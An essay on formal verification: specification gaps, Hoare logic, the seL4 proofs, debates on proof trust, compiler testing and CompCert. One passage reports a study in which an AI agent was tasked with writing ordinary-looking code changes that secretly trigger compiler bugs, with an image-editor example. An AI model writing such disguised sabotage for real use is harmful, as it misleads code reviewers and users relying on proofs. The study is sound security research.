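A radar measures distance by timing echoes. The station's search radars had an estimated range of 2,500 nautical miles, according to Ray's *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, a declassified Air Force history. An echo from that distance returns in about 0.03 seconds. Echoes from the moon took 2.6 seconds. By then the radar had sent many more pulses, so a moon echo could look like the echo of a later pulse from something much closer. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* reports that the radars had "worked up to every specification".

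Wright (2015), in *The Moon and Nuclear War*, notes that accounts of the reaction differ. *Time* describes a "frantic flap" across the continent. In Smith's version, officers called an informal conference and found an attack unlikely, partly because the Soviet leader Khrushchev was in New York. The military histories describe a calmer response. Ray records an alarm at level five, the highest at the time, which staff at the North American air defence command (NORAD) treated as false because the system predicted no points of impact. Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, in *The Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning 1945-1972*, give the same reason and add that the bomber command also treated the alarm as false. The calmer version seems more likely, since two official studies agree on it, but in every version people had to work out that the system was wrong.

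Nobody had proved the warning software correct, but Smith claims that a proof would not have helped, and the system's requirements support this. According to Ray's summary, the Air Force required in 1957 that the system reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. A program could have met these requirements in full and still raised an alarm at the moon. A broader requirement, such as "raise the alarm only for missiles", would have covered the moon without mentioning it. But to prove that a program met that requirement, somebody would have had to list everything that can produce an echo, including the moon.

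Engineers soon stopped the system from reacting to the moon. Ray describes later false alarms caused by vehicles near the antennas, maintenance equipment, and satellites and their fragments. People could understand and fix each cause once they had seen it.

### Proofs that held while the specification fell short

Jon Bentley's binary search, from the first section, is one documented case. Its proof treats positions in the list as ordinary whole numbers, so in Smith's terms, the model of arithmetic doesn't fit the machine.

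WPA2, a standard that protects Wi-Fi networks, was missing a requirement. Before a phone and a router send data, they exchange four messages to agree on a fresh encryption key. In 2005 researchers proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and confirms the identity of both sides. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed that an attacker could repeat the third message to make the phone install the same key again. This reset a counter whose values must never repeat under one key, so the attacker could decrypt some of the traffic without learning the key. The properties proved in 2005 were still true, but they didn't include the requirement that a device install each key only once.

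Sometimes nobody knows yet that a requirement exists. The essay *Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* gives the example of Paul Kocher's discovery that an attacker can work out a device's secret key from how much time or power it uses to encrypt something. A proof that encryption code always produces the right output doesn't rule out either attack.

### Checking a specification

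People can prove further things about the specification itself. For example, if it lists the operations that users of a computer may perform, they can try to prove that no sequence of them lets one user read another's private files. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel with a proof of correctness, have proved security properties of this kind. People can also try to prove that every permitted input has at least one acceptable output, which would have exposed the problem with 13.

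Another check is to define the same idea in two ways and prove the definitions equivalent. Software Foundations does this for "in order", with one definition comparing neighbouring numbers and the other comparing numbers at any two positions. This would expose a slip in either definition. But both accept the empty list, so a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy either one. Proving them equivalent wouldn't reveal that the sorting specification must also require the output to be a permutation of the input, because proofs about a specification only check properties that somebody has thought to state.

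Testing a specification can raise some of those questions. The essay on formal verification recommends running a program on many random inputs and checking each output against the specification. If a check fails, either the program or the specification may be wrong. However, this method can't detect a specification that is too weak, because a correct sorting program will always satisfy it. To find the weakness, the tester also has to check whether the specification rejects bad outputs, such as an empty list for the input [3, 1, 2].

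In a larger example from the essay, several groups have written formal definitions of the C language, which a proof about a C compiler needs. They tested these definitions by comparing the behaviour they predicted for large collections of C programs with what various compilers produced. The comparison is useful even though the definitions are supposed to show when a compiler is wrong, because compilers from different makers are unlikely to share all their bugs. Disagreements show where somebody needs to look. These tests would miss a misreading of the standard that every compiler shares. Testing is useful even after a successful proof. seL4's developers still test code they have proved correct, to confirm that the kernel's interface does what they intended.

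Some specifications can also run as programs. A computer could check every pair of whole numbers from −14 to 14 and print those that satisfy A × B = 14. It would print eight pairs, including 1 and 14 as well as −1 and −14, which would reveal both mistakes in Smith's example before anyone wrote the real program. Many specifications are too slow to run this way, or cover infinitely many cases. Running a specification also shows only what happens inside the model. Smith makes the same point about military simulations, which test a system against its designers' assumptions, so a simulation that left out the moon would never have set off the alarm.

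Independent reviewers may know things that a specification's writers don't. An astronomer reading the radar requirements might have asked about the moon. Review works best for short specifications. The specification for sorting takes two lines, whereas the C standard has hundreds of pages, and readers still report ambiguities and mistakes in it after decades. Reviewers can also miss the same things the writers missed, especially if they have the same training.

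### From what people want to what they write

None of these methods can prove that a specification captures what people want. Such a proof would need a precise statement of what people want as well as a precise specification, and what people want isn't already stated precisely. Anyone who writes it down precisely has produced another specification, and we can ask whether that one captures what people want.

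It may also be unclear whose wishes count. Smith describes a chain in which the people want peace, the President takes this to mean a strong defence, and the Defense Department takes that to mean nuclear weapons. Further down the chain, a technician has to write a program that distinguishes two volts from four volts on a wire. The technician's program can be correct even if someone higher up has misunderstood what the people wanted.

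Designers can make the proof easier by specifying only what happens inside the machine, such as "raise this line by 3 volts." The requirements people care about, such as "launch a missile only if the attack is real," are much harder to state formally.

*Artificial Intelligence and Formal Verification Part 3* accepts that specifications will have gaps and calls verification a "ratchet". When engineers discover a missing requirement, they add it, repair the program and prove everything again. The old guarantees remain, and the same gap can't reappear as long as the engineers keep the proofs up to date. This approach works well for encryption software and compilers, where people can find and correct most mistakes in use, but less well for systems whose first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Smith points out that people normally trust a program because it has worked for some time where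 they use it, and that the planned missile defence system could have been tested this way only in a nuclear war.

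## Proving that the code does it

An engineer can prove that a program meets its specification by working through the code one statement at a time. Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed this method in the late 1960s, and most proofs about software still use some form of it.

### Hoare triples and the repaired average

The Hoare triple {P} S {Q} means that if P is true before statement S runs, and S finishes, then Q is true afterwards. If {P} S {Q} and {Q} T {R} both hold, then so does {P} S; T {R}. A proof about a long piece of code can therefore consist of many short proofs.

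The averaging function from the first section overflowed because it added its two numbers before halving. The usual repair is to add half the difference to the smaller number:

```c
int32_t average(int32_t a, int32_t b) {
    return a + (b - a) / 2;
}
```

The precondition is 0 ≤ a ≤ b, and b is at most 2³¹ − 1 because of its type. The postcondition is that the result r equals (a + b)/2, rounded towards zero. We also have to show that nothing overflows on the way. Here are the function's three operations, with a condition before and after each:

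```
{ 0 <= a <= b <= 2^31 - 1 }
d = b - a
{ 0 <= d <= b }
h = d / 2
{ 0 <= h <= d }
r = a + h
{ a <= r <= b,  and r = (a + b)/2 rounded towards zero }
```

1. Since a ≤ b, the difference d is not negative. Since a ≥ 0, it is no larger than b, which fits in 32 bits, so the subtraction can't overflow.
2. Half of a non-negative number lies between zero and that number, so h fits too. C rounds towards zero when it divides, which here means rounding down.
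3. Since h ≤ d = b − a, the sum a + h is at most b, so the addition can't overflow either.
4. Because a is a whole number, it makes no difference whether we add it before or after rounding down. So r is a + (b − a)/2 rounded down, which is (a + b)/2 rounded down. As a + b is not negative, this is the same as rounding towards zero.

These four steps cover all 2.3 × 10¹⁸ permitted pairs. The precondition excludes inputs that would make the function fail. If a = −2,000,000,000 and b = 2,000,000,000, the difference is 4,000,000,000 and the subtraction overflows. If a = 3 and b = 0, nothing overflows, but the function returns 2 instead of 1, which is the true average of 1.5 rounded down. A binary search can use the function safely because its lower position is never negative and never exceeds its upper position while the search is running.

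### Loops

We can't write a condition between every two steps of a loop that may run any number of times. Instead, we look for an invariant that is true when the loop starts and that each round preserves. If I is the invariant and C is the condition for going round again, the rule is:

if {I and C} body {I}, then {I} while C: body {I and not C}

The computer scientist W. D. Maurer gives a good example in a letter printed in *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). His program sorts 100 numbers, here numbered from 1:

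```python
i = 1
while i < 100:
    if A[i] <= A[i+1]:
        i = i + 1
    else:
        A[i], A[i+1] = A[i+1], A[i]      # swap the two
        if i > 1:
            i = i - 1
        else:
            i = i + 1
```

A suitable invariant is that the first i numbers are in order. This is true at the start, because a single number is always in order. If the next number is at least as large as the i-th, the first i + 1 numbers are in order, so i can go up by one. Otherwise, the program swaps the two numbers and i goes down by one, since the numbers before them are still in order. If the swap was at the start of the list, i can go up instead, because the first two numbers are now in order. When the loop ends, i is 100, so the whole list is in order. The list is also a permutation of the input, because the program only swaps numbers.

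The invariant doesn't show that the loop ends, and Maurer's colleague was stuck on this. The usual method is to find a whole number that never goes below zero while the loop is running and gets smaller every round. The obvious candidate, 100 − i, doesn't work because i keeps going back. Maurer's solution uses U, the number of pairs anywhere in the list that are in the wrong order. Each swap reduces U by one, but rounds without a swap leave it unchanged, so Maurer combined it with i:

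2U − i + 99

Without a swap, i goes up by 1 and the total falls by 1. With a swap and a step back, 2U falls by 2 and i falls by 1, so the total again falls by 1. With a swap at the start of the list, the total falls by 3. A list of 100 numbers has 4,950 pairs, so the total starts at 9,998 at most, and the loop ends within 9,999 rounds.

### Choosing a method

Few people would do this by hand for thousands of lines of code. Engineers can choose from several kinds of tool, which differ in how much they can prove and how much human work they need.

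| Method | What it can establish | Work for people | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type system | No operation receives the wrong kind of data | Declaring types | Ordinary types don't describe correct results |
| Static analysis | Certain errors, such as overflow, never happen | Sorting out false alarms | Covers only the kinds of error its makers chose |
| Model checking | A stated property holds in every state the system can reach | Stating the properties, often building a model | The number of states can grow too fast |
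| Automatic verifier | Each function meets its specification | Writing specifications and invariants | The automatic prover may fail to find a proof |
| Proof assistant | Anything that people can state and prove | Guiding the proof, often for years | Cost |

The averaging function shows some of the differences between these methods. C's type system accepts both the faulty and repaired versions, because every value in them has the type `int32_t`. A simple static analyser works out a range for each variable. For two non-negative inputs, it finds that a + b could reach 4,294,967,294 and correctly warns of an overflow. But if it stores only these ranges, it loses the fact that a ≤ b, so it calculates that the repaired function could reach 3,221,225,470 and gives a false alarm. A model checker can turn the function into a logical formula and have a solver search for a pair of inputs that breaks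 the specification. This works well for short code without loops, but gets harder as loops and memory multiply the possible states.

Dafny is a programming language with an automatic verifier. A programmer writes the specification next to the code:

```dafny
newtype int32 = x: int | -0x8000_0000 <= x < 0x8000_0000

method Average(a: int32, b: int32) returns (r: int32)
  requires 0 <= a <= b
  ensures r as int == (a as int + b as int) / 2
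{
  r := a + (b - a) / 2;
}
```

Dafny works out which formulas have to be true and passes them to an automatic solver. For a function as simple as this one, the programmer doesn't need to do anything more. If the last line were `(a + b) / 2`, Dafny would report that the sum may not fit. For harder code, programmers have to supply loop invariants and intermediate steps, and they have to trust the solver, which is a large program.

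With a proof assistant, people choose the steps of the proof and the computer checks them. Some proof assistants have no boundary between types and proofs. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009), in *Social processes, program verification and all that*, describe types that can contain anything from a basic description of the data to a complete specification. A programmer can then gain certainty "in instalments", in the words of a paper they quote. A programmer can even prove that a suitable output always exists and have the computer extract a program from the proof. The program may be slow, though. The most natural proof that every list can be sorted will probably produce insertion sort instead of a faster method.

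### The layers of seL4's proof

The best-known large proof about working code concerns the operating system kernel seL4. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has unlimited access to the hardware, so a bug in it can affect everything else on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, so it leaves as much as possible, including file systems and most device drivers, to ordinary programs outside the kernel. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, puts its size at 10,000 to 12,000 lines of code, compared with tens of millions for mainstream operating systems.

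*seL4* (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009) describes the original proof, carried out in the proof assistant Isabelle. The proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes what each operation does. The executable specification adds how the kernel does it, including its data structures. The third is the C code itself.

The scheduler, which decides which program runs next, illustrates the difference. In the abstract specification, it may pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. In the executable specification, it must choose by priority, with programs of equal priority taking turns. The C code implements this rule by updating queues in memory.

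The developers proved that each description refines the one above it, which means that it does only what the higher one allows. The proof needs a relation R that matches states of the two descriptions. For example, the abstract specification keeps its record of access rights as a tree and the executable one keeps it as a linked list, so R has to define which list represents which tree. Then, for every step that the lower description can take from a state s to a state s′, the developers prove:

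if R(σ, s), then the upper description can step from σ to some σ′ with R(σ′, s′)

If the abstract specification and the C code start in matching states, they still match after one step, and therefore after any number of steps. Any Hoare triple that holds for the specification then also holds for the code, so people can reason about the specification, which is about a third as long. The model lets programs outside the kernel do anything to the memory they can access, so the theorem holds even when those programs are malicious.

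The security properties sit above the abstract specification. Integrity means that a program can't change data without permission, and availability means that it can't block other programs' access to their resources. Confidentiality means that it can't learn other programs' data without permission. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) explains why confidentiality was harder to prove than integrity. We can check whether a program changed some data by comparing the data before and after, but to check whether it learned a secret, we have to compare two runs that differ only in the secret and show that the program can't tell them apart.

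A kernel can refine its specification and still leak a secret. Suppose the specification allows the kernel to set a public variable to either 0 or 1. A kernel that sets it to 0 when a secret is true and to 1 otherwise meets this specification but reveals the secret. The developers therefore had to write a version of the specification without such free choices. They also changed the scheduler so that its choice of which group of programs to run next could not depend on what another group was doing.

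Below the C code, a separate check connects it to the machine code on some processors.

### What the proof cost

The first proof took 11 person-years, and the team spent roughly nine more on proof tools and libraries. Designing and writing the kernel took only 2.2 person-years. The proof came to 200,000 lines for about 8,500 lines of C, or more than 20 lines of proof for each line of code. By 2014 the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines, and Heiser now puts the proofs at well over a million lines.

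Most of the work went into invariants, which took 80% of the effort in the step from the abstract to the executable specification. seL4's developers proved more than 150 of them, such as that every link in a list has a matching link back. Proving an invariant like this takes a lot of work because the developers have to show that no operation in the kernel breaks it, including operations unrelated to the list.

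The proof also found bugs. People using the kernel had found 16 defects in the C code before its verification began in earnest. According to Klein and colleagues, verification found another 144. Many were simple slips, such as typing errors or misreadings of the specification, but they could often crash the kernel or open a security hole. In one case, the hardware used the value 255 to mean "no interrupt", but one place in the code checked for 0.

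The work needed for later changes varied a great deal. For a new operation that combined several existing ones, the design and code took a day and the proof less than a week. Another change affected less than 5% of the code but broke assumptions throughout the kernel, and repairing the proof took about a year of one person's work, or 17% of the original effort. Heiser says the effort grows with the square of the specification's size, so a specification ten times as long might take a hundred times the work. Splitting a system into independent modules can reduce the work, but the parts of a microkernel depend heavily on one another. Heiser thinks verification costs no more than traditional methods for highly reliable code, but is worth the expense only for software that many people will reuse.

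### seL4's record and its status in 2026

The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the kernel's verified code since the team completed the proof in 2009. Heiser quotes a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per thousand lines, which would mean 10 to 30 bugs in a kernel of this size. The project is judging its own work, but the code and proofs are public, and users have had more than 15 years to report a defect.

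The unverified parts are a useful comparison because they come from the same project and developers test them in similar ways. They have fewer defects than normal software, but the project has still found some in the versions for several processor cores and for Intel's virtualisation features, in the boot code, and in its assumptions about compilers and hardware. So the verified code's clean record probably isn't just due to careful programmers or a lack of testing.

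The proofs don't cover every version of seL4. In March 2026, Heiser listed the proof of confidentiality on 64-bit Arm processors as unfinished. Proofcraft has since completed it, according to *seL4 security proofs now complete on AArch64*. All the proofs still apply only to a single processor core, and work on a multicore version continues. The mixed-criticality version limits each task's processor time so that less important tasks can't delay critical ones. It is also unverified, but Heiser expects a proof in 2027. The carmaker NIO already uses seL4 in electric cars it sells to the public.

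### What the proofs assume

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions that have to hold for the theorems to apply to a real machine:

- About 340 lines of handwritten assembly code on Arm are correct. Most of them handle entering and leaving the kernel.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code put the kernel into the right starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model describes, and nobody tampers with it or runs it outside its operating conditions.
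- The code that manages the processor's caches and its stored address translations is correct.
- The kernel's own view of memory stays consistent. The developers proved the conditions they thought necessary for this, but Isabelle didn't force them to find every such condition.
- Devices that can write directly to memory, as many network cards do, don't overwrite the kernel. Either somebody has to verify the drivers for such devices, or the hardware has to restrict what the devices can reach.
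- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information could leak. The developers know that this is false, because the model leaves out timing.

Confidentiality also depends on how people set up the system. For example, they have to turn off all interrupts except the timer's, so device drivers must keep checking whether their device needs attention.

A list like this is much shorter than the kernel, and engineers can review or test each item on it. But checking the assumption that the hardware works, which covers an entire processor, is much harder than reviewing 340 lines of assembly code.

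### The objection of De Millo, Lipton and Perlis

Long before anyone had verified a system like seL4, De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979) that program verification was bound to fail. Their argument starts from mathematics, where a published proof isn't reliable just because its author followed the rules of logic. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before someone found the mistake. In another case, an American and a Japanese group published contradictory results, and neither could find an error in the other's proof. Mathematicians come to trust a theorem by explaining it to colleagues, simplifying it, generalising it and using it in other work, which tends to expose mistakes.

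According to De Millo and colleagues, none of this can happen to a proof about a program, because it is too long and dull for anyone to read. They imagined a 300-line program with a 20,000-line verification, which people could only believe blindly or not at all. They also argued that real software has huge specifications that keep changing. The French national railway's payroll, for example, used more than 3,000 pay rates. Because a tiny change can ruin a program, they saw no reason to expect that an old proof would help with a new version. They predicted that an automatic verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'" for any real system.

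De Millo and colleagues had written that nobody would rush to tell a colleague about a verification. In *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs*, Maurer replied with a sorting example. While driving away from a visit, he had thought of counting all the pairs in the wrong order, and had turned round to tell his colleague. More importantly, Maurer pointed out that nobody reads the machine code a compiler produces, and that people could come to trust a proof checker as they trust a compiler. Leslie Lamport, another computer scientist, objected to deciding whether a theorem is correct "by a general election", and compared an unverified program to a conjecture.

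Other readers agreed with De Millo and colleagues for practical reasons. Richard Hill, who had worked on statistical software for ten years, couldn't remember a case where a proof would have been useful. He cited a survey of 69 organisations in which 17% of maintenance time went on emergency fixes and routine debugging, while 40% went on improvements that users had asked for. When software keeps changing to meet users' requests, proving that it meets an old specification may not be very useful.

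Asperti and colleagues gave a fuller reply thirty years later. They argued that a traditional proof both certifies that a statement is true and explains why, and that a computer can do the certifying and leave the explaining to people. Mathematicians now need computer checking too, because some of their own proofs are too long to check by hand. Referees spent three years on Thomas Hales's proof of the best way to stack spheres and still couldn't fully confirm it, so Hales started a project to check it by computer, which succeeded in 2014. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem was wrong, but the theorem has had a machine-checked proof since 2005.

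seL4 refutes the prediction that no real system would ever pass. It also answers part of the argument about change, since the developers have kept its proofs up to date for well over a decade, although the 5% change that cost 17% of the original effort shows that the problem was real. De Millo and colleagues were right that hardly anyone would read the proofs. People can still discuss the specification and the list of assumptions, which are much shorter, and these are the parts that a computer can't check for them.

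The designers of Euclid, a language intended for verified programs, left out special provisions for handling errors during a run because verified programs weren't supposed to have any. De Millo and colleagues compared this to the Titanic, and their warning is still good advice. Proving a program correct on the assumption that memory works doesn't justify removing the code that detects faulty memory.

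### Who checks the checker

In another of the 1979 letters, Harvey Abramson asked why anyone should believe a program verifier that returned "Verified" when run on itself. If a second verifier had to check the first, something would have to check the second, and so on without end.

Most proof assistants deal with this by making the part that must be trusted very small. Isabelle uses a design from LCF, a 1970s system. It stores theorems as a special type of data, which only a small part of the program, called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel), can create. Each function in the kernel applies one rule of logic. For instance, one function takes the theorems "A implies B" and "A" and returns the theorem "B". The rest of the program, including automatic proof search, has to use these functions to create theorems. If a search procedure has a bug, or an AI program suggests a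 bad step, the proof usually fails instead of producing a false theorem. The kernel of HOL Light, a related proof assistant, has only about 400 lines. Isabelle can also export its proofs so that a separate small program can check them again.

Even small kernels have had bugs. In 2015 Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu published an example in which Isabelle accepted two definitions that referred to each other. One defined a type T whose only members were "true" and a value c. The other defined c as the statement that T has at least two different members. If c is true, then T has only one member, so c is false. If c is false, then T has two members, so c is true. Anyone could use this contradiction to prove anything, including that a faulty program is correct. Isabelle now rejects such definitions. Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported in 2020 that people had found about one critical bug a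 year in Coq, the proof assistant now called Rocq.

A bug of this kind affects a proof only if the proof uses it, and someone proving a true statement is unlikely to do that by accident. The risk is greater if the proof's author wants to deceive, or if a program searches for anything the checker will accept.

People can also verify the checker. Sozeau and colleagues wrote a checker for most of Coq's logic and proved in Coq that the checker is correct. In 2022 another group presented Candle, a version of HOL Light proved correct down to its machine code. Abramson's regress doesn't disappear completely, because Coq's logic, like ZFC, can't prove its own consistency if it is consistent. Sozeau and colleagues therefore had to assume an important property of Coq's logic. But many mathematicians have studied that logic, so this assumption is much easier to accept than one about thousands of lines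 of new code.

seL4's developers advise anyone who is worried about the proof to worry about its assumptions first. Their experience so far supports this, since they have found defects in every class of code that the proofs leave out, but none in the verified code that a faulty proof might have hidden.

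## Guaranteeing the compiler

The proof of seL4 is mostly about C code, but a processor runs the machine code that a compiler makes from it. Even when the C code looks right, the machine code may not do what the programmer meant, either because the programmer used an operation whose behavior C leaves undefined or because the compiler has a bug.

### Undefined behaviour

Suppose a programmer learns that the averaging function can overflow and adds a check. The inputs are positions in a list, so they are never negative:

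```c
int32_t average(int32_t a, int32_t b) {   // a and b are never negative
    if (a + b < a)                        // did the sum wrap round?
        return ((int64_t)a + b) / 2;      // if so, add in 64 bits
    return (a + b) / 2;
}
```

This looks safe to someone who knows how RISC-V adds. The sum of 2,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000 wraps round to a negative number, which is less than `a`. The function should then add again in 64 bits and return the right average.

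But signed overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume that a + b is always the true sum. The true sum is less than a only when b is negative, so the compiler can replace the test with `b < 0`. If it can work out from the rest of the program that b is never negative, it can delete the test and the line below it. Either way, the function will probably return −647,483,648 again.

The compiler has followed the standard, and the same assumption lets it speed up many harmless programs, but the results can be strange. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) reports that three major compilers treated (x + 1) > x as true for every x, but also calculated the largest integer plus 1 as the smallest integer. It also describes a case from Google's Native Client, a system for running untrusted code safely. After routine tidying, the code shifted a 32-bit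 number by 32 places, which C leaves undefined, and the compiler turned a security check into an instruction that did nothing.

The programmer can avoid the problem by testing `if (b > INT32_MAX - a)` before adding. The subtraction can't overflow because `a` isn't negative. GCC, a widely used free compiler, also has an option that makes signed numbers wrap round, as they do in Java. A proof about the source code helps if it covers undefined behaviour. The proof of the repaired averaging function in the previous section showed that none of its three operations can overflow, so the compiler's assumption is true for every permitted input.

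### Testing compilers with random programs

A compiler can also get a perfectly well-defined program wrong. Yang and colleagues give this example:

```c
int foo(void) {
    signed char x = 1;
    unsigned char y = 255;
    return x > y;
}
```

Since 1 is not greater than 255, the function should return 0, but the version of GCC that came with Ubuntu Linux 8.04.1 produced code that returned 1. This happened even with optimisation (rewriting a program to make it faster) turned off. Ubuntu's developers had changed GCC heavily, and the original version didn't have this bug.

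Yang and colleagues spent three years looking for such bugs with Csmith, a program that writes random C programs. Nobody knows in advance what a random program should output, so they used differential testing, which meant compiling each program with several compilers, running the compiled versions and comparing their outputs. When the output from one compiler's version differed from the majority, they suspected that compiler.

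This only works if the C standard allows just one output for each program. C99, the 1999 version of the standard, has 191 kinds of undefined behaviour and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where compilers may choose between several meanings. Csmith has to avoid undefined behaviour and make sure that unspecified behaviour can't affect the output. For example, it replaces any addition that might overflow with a call to a function that checks first. At the end, each program prints a checksum, a single number calculated from the values of its global variables.

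This test would miss mistakes that all compilers share, but Yang and colleagues never saw even two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output for a Csmith program. They think this is because most bugs are in the middle stages of compilation, which differ a lot from one compiler to another.

They reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. GCC's developers gave 25 of the 79 GCC bugs their highest priority, which blocks a release. Some programmers turn optimisation off to avoid compiler bugs, but 11 of the wrong-code bugs in GCC and LLVM appeared without any optimisation. (LLVM is the other main free compiler system, and compilers for many languages use it.)

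To compare compiler versions, Yang and colleagues ran a million random programs through each. The rate of wrong results was 7.5% in LLVM 2.4 and 0.0002% in LLVM 2.8. The rate fell partly because LLVM's developers had fixed the bugs that Csmith found, so the low rate doesn't show that few bugs of other kinds remained. At the time, Csmith's programs had no floating-point numbers, text strings or recursion.

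### Bugs that stayed hidden for years

People have tested GCC and LLVM heavily ever since and still find miscompilations. In *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, Ni and Li (2025) wanted test programs that looked more like real code. Language models can write such code, but earlier tools that used them mostly produced short programs, many of them invalid. One produced valid C only 37% of the time. Invalid programs can make a compiler crash, but they can't reveal a miscompilation, because they have no correct output to compare against.

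Ni and Li's tool, LegoFuzz, uses a language model only to prepare a library of functions. The model rewrote functions from 146 open-source projects so that each could run on its own. LegoFuzz then ran them on random inputs and recorded which inputs caused no undefined behaviour. The resulting library has about 550,000 functions and cost $394. To make a test program, LegoFuzz combines functions from the library, for instance by replacing a number in one function with a call to another function that returns the same number. The programs can be tens of thousands of lines long, and each takes about 0.02 seconds to generate.

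The functions exposed no bugs when tested one at a time. Combining them led to 66 bug reports for GCC and LLVM, including 30 miscompilations. Eight reports duplicated bugs that other people had found at about the same time. Ni and Li traced one GCC miscompilation to code dating from at least 2006, so the bug went unnoticed through nearly two decades of use and testing.

Whether such bugs matter depends on whether real programs trigger them. In *Proving the Wrong Program*, Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson (2026) studied this for zero-knowledge virtual machines (zkVMs). A zkVM runs a program and produces a short cryptographic proof that the program gave a certain output. Others can check the proof without running the program again, which is useful for blockchains. But the proof is about the machine code, so if the compiler has made a mistake, a zkVM that works perfectly will produce a valid proof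 of a wrong result.

Tan and colleagues collected 88 known miscompilation bugs that affect the language Rust, whose compiler uses LLVM. For each bug, they built two compilers that were identical except that one contained the bug. 48 of the bugs led to a wrong output on the zkVM SP1, and 46 did on another zkVM, Jolt. Most of the others needed processor features that a zkVM doesn't have.

Existing programs were rarely at risk. The researchers built 13 real SP1 programs with the faulty and the corrected compilers, which gave 552 pairs of builds. In 447 pairs the two files were identical, so they would behave the same on any input. In the other 105 pairs the files differed, but they contained the same code or gave the same output on every input the researchers tried.

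To test what an attacker could do, they then asked an AI agent to write small changes to 20 projects. Each change had to look like an ordinary improvement and keep the source code's behaviour the same, but trigger a known compiler bug. The agent succeeded in 12 of 366 combinations of project and bug, spread across 11 of the 20 projects, at a median cost of about $40 per project. Four of the 12 successful changes made the program produce a wrong output, and the other eight made it fail on a valid input.

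One of them affects an image editor that can brighten or darken a photo by up to 128 steps. An 8-bit signed number ranges from −128 to 127, so −128 has no positive counterpart, and negating it in Rust's wrapping arithmetic gives −128 again. The agent's code uses this fact to recognise −128 and send it to an existing library function. LLVM wrongly assumed that the negation couldn't overflow, so the check for −128 failed. The program then darkened the photo by zero steps, and SP1 would have proved that the unchanged photo was the darkened one. A reviewer could have missed this error even after proving the source code correct, because LLVM introduced it.

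### What a compiler proof has to establish

Instead of looking for miscompilations, people can try to prove that a compiler never produces one. Leroy (2009), in *A formally verified compiler back-end*, works out exactly what they would have to prove. As in the first section, S ⇓ B means that program S can run with observable behaviour B. Let S be the source program and C the compiled one. The obvious requirement is that they can do exactly the same things:

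for all B, S ⇓ B if and only if C ⇓ B

This is too strict. In `f() + g()`, the C standard doesn't fix which function the program calls first. If both functions print something, the source program has two permitted behaviours, but the compiled program needs only one of them. Also, if a program divides by zero and never uses the result, C gives the program no meaning. A compiler that removes the unused division turns it into a program that works, and nobody would call that a bug. Leroy therefore uses a weaker requirement:

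if S is safe, then for all B, C ⇓ B ⟹ S ⇓ B

A verified compiler comes with a formal proof that whenever it produces code from a safe program, meaning one that can't go wrong, the code behaves as the source program does. The compiler may report an error instead, so a compiler that rejected every program would count as verified, though it would be useless.

The weaker requirement is enough to carry a proof about source code over to machine code. Suppose somebody has proved that S meets its specification, which includes never going wrong. Anything C does is then something S could have done, so C meets the specification too.

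It is easier to prove the opposite direction, that C can do whatever a safe S can do, because the proof can follow the source program one step at a time. By itself this would leave open that C can also do other things. Leroy rules this out by proving that the machine code is deterministic:

1. Suppose S is safe and C runs with behaviour B.
2. S has at least one behaviour. Call it B′. Since S is safe, B′ doesn't go wrong.
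3. By the easier proof, C can also run with behaviour B′.
4. C is deterministic, so it has only one behaviour for given inputs. Therefore B and B′ are the same, and S can run with behaviour B.

CompCert, a C compiler built by Leroy and colleagues, translates a program in many small passes. Each pass has its own proof that it preserves the program's behavior, and together the proofs cover the whole translation. For example, the proof for a pass that replaces division by 2 with a shift must cover negative odd numbers, because a shift alone rounds them down while C division rounds them toward zero. The developers wrote most of CompCert in the language of the proof assistant Rocq, which then converts it into an ordinary program.

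CompCert's developers also had to define precisely what C programs mean. They chose to have signed integers wrap round on overflow, although the C standard doesn't require this. CompCert therefore keeps the check `a + b < a`, and the original averaging function always returns −647,483,648 for the inputs above.

### CompCert's remaining bugs

Csmith found wrong-code bugs in CompCert at first. One version compiled `-1 <= (1 && x)` to 0, although the correct result is 1. This bug and five similar ones were in the front end, which reads the source text and works out the type of each value. The proof didn't cover the front end at the time. In another case, CompCert produced an instruction containing a number too large for its 16-bit field, and the assembler rejected it.

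CompCert's main developer later extended the proof to more of the front end. Yang and colleagues then tested the development version for about six CPU-years and found no more wrong code. This is strong evidence that the proof made a difference, because Csmith had found wrong code in each commercial compiler within a few hours.

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined every bug they could find in the history of CompCert and two compilers based on it. None was in a verified part. Two were in rare cases of the front end's typing rules. Most were in the last step, where unproved code expands some compound instructions and prints the result as text for the assembler. In one case, this code printed the inputs of a combined multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. In another, it produced wrong code for copying a block of memory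 on four processor families, and nothing reported an error.

Some mistakes were in the formal description of the processor. Several compound instructions overwrote registers (the processor's small, fast storage) that CompCert's description listed as unchanged. This did no harm because CompCert kept nothing important in those registers. But somebody could have added an optimisation that used them, proved it correct, and still got a compiler that produced wrong code.

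CompCert also assumes that a program's requests for more memory always succeed, and its theorem doesn't cover calls between code it compiles and code from other compilers. Monniaux and Boulmé think that most of the bugs they found call for ordinary engineering, such as testing every case in the printing code. They found no bugs in two other unproved areas that interest researchers more, the conversion from Rocq and the use of unproved helper programs.

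### CakeML and a verified compiler for Dafny

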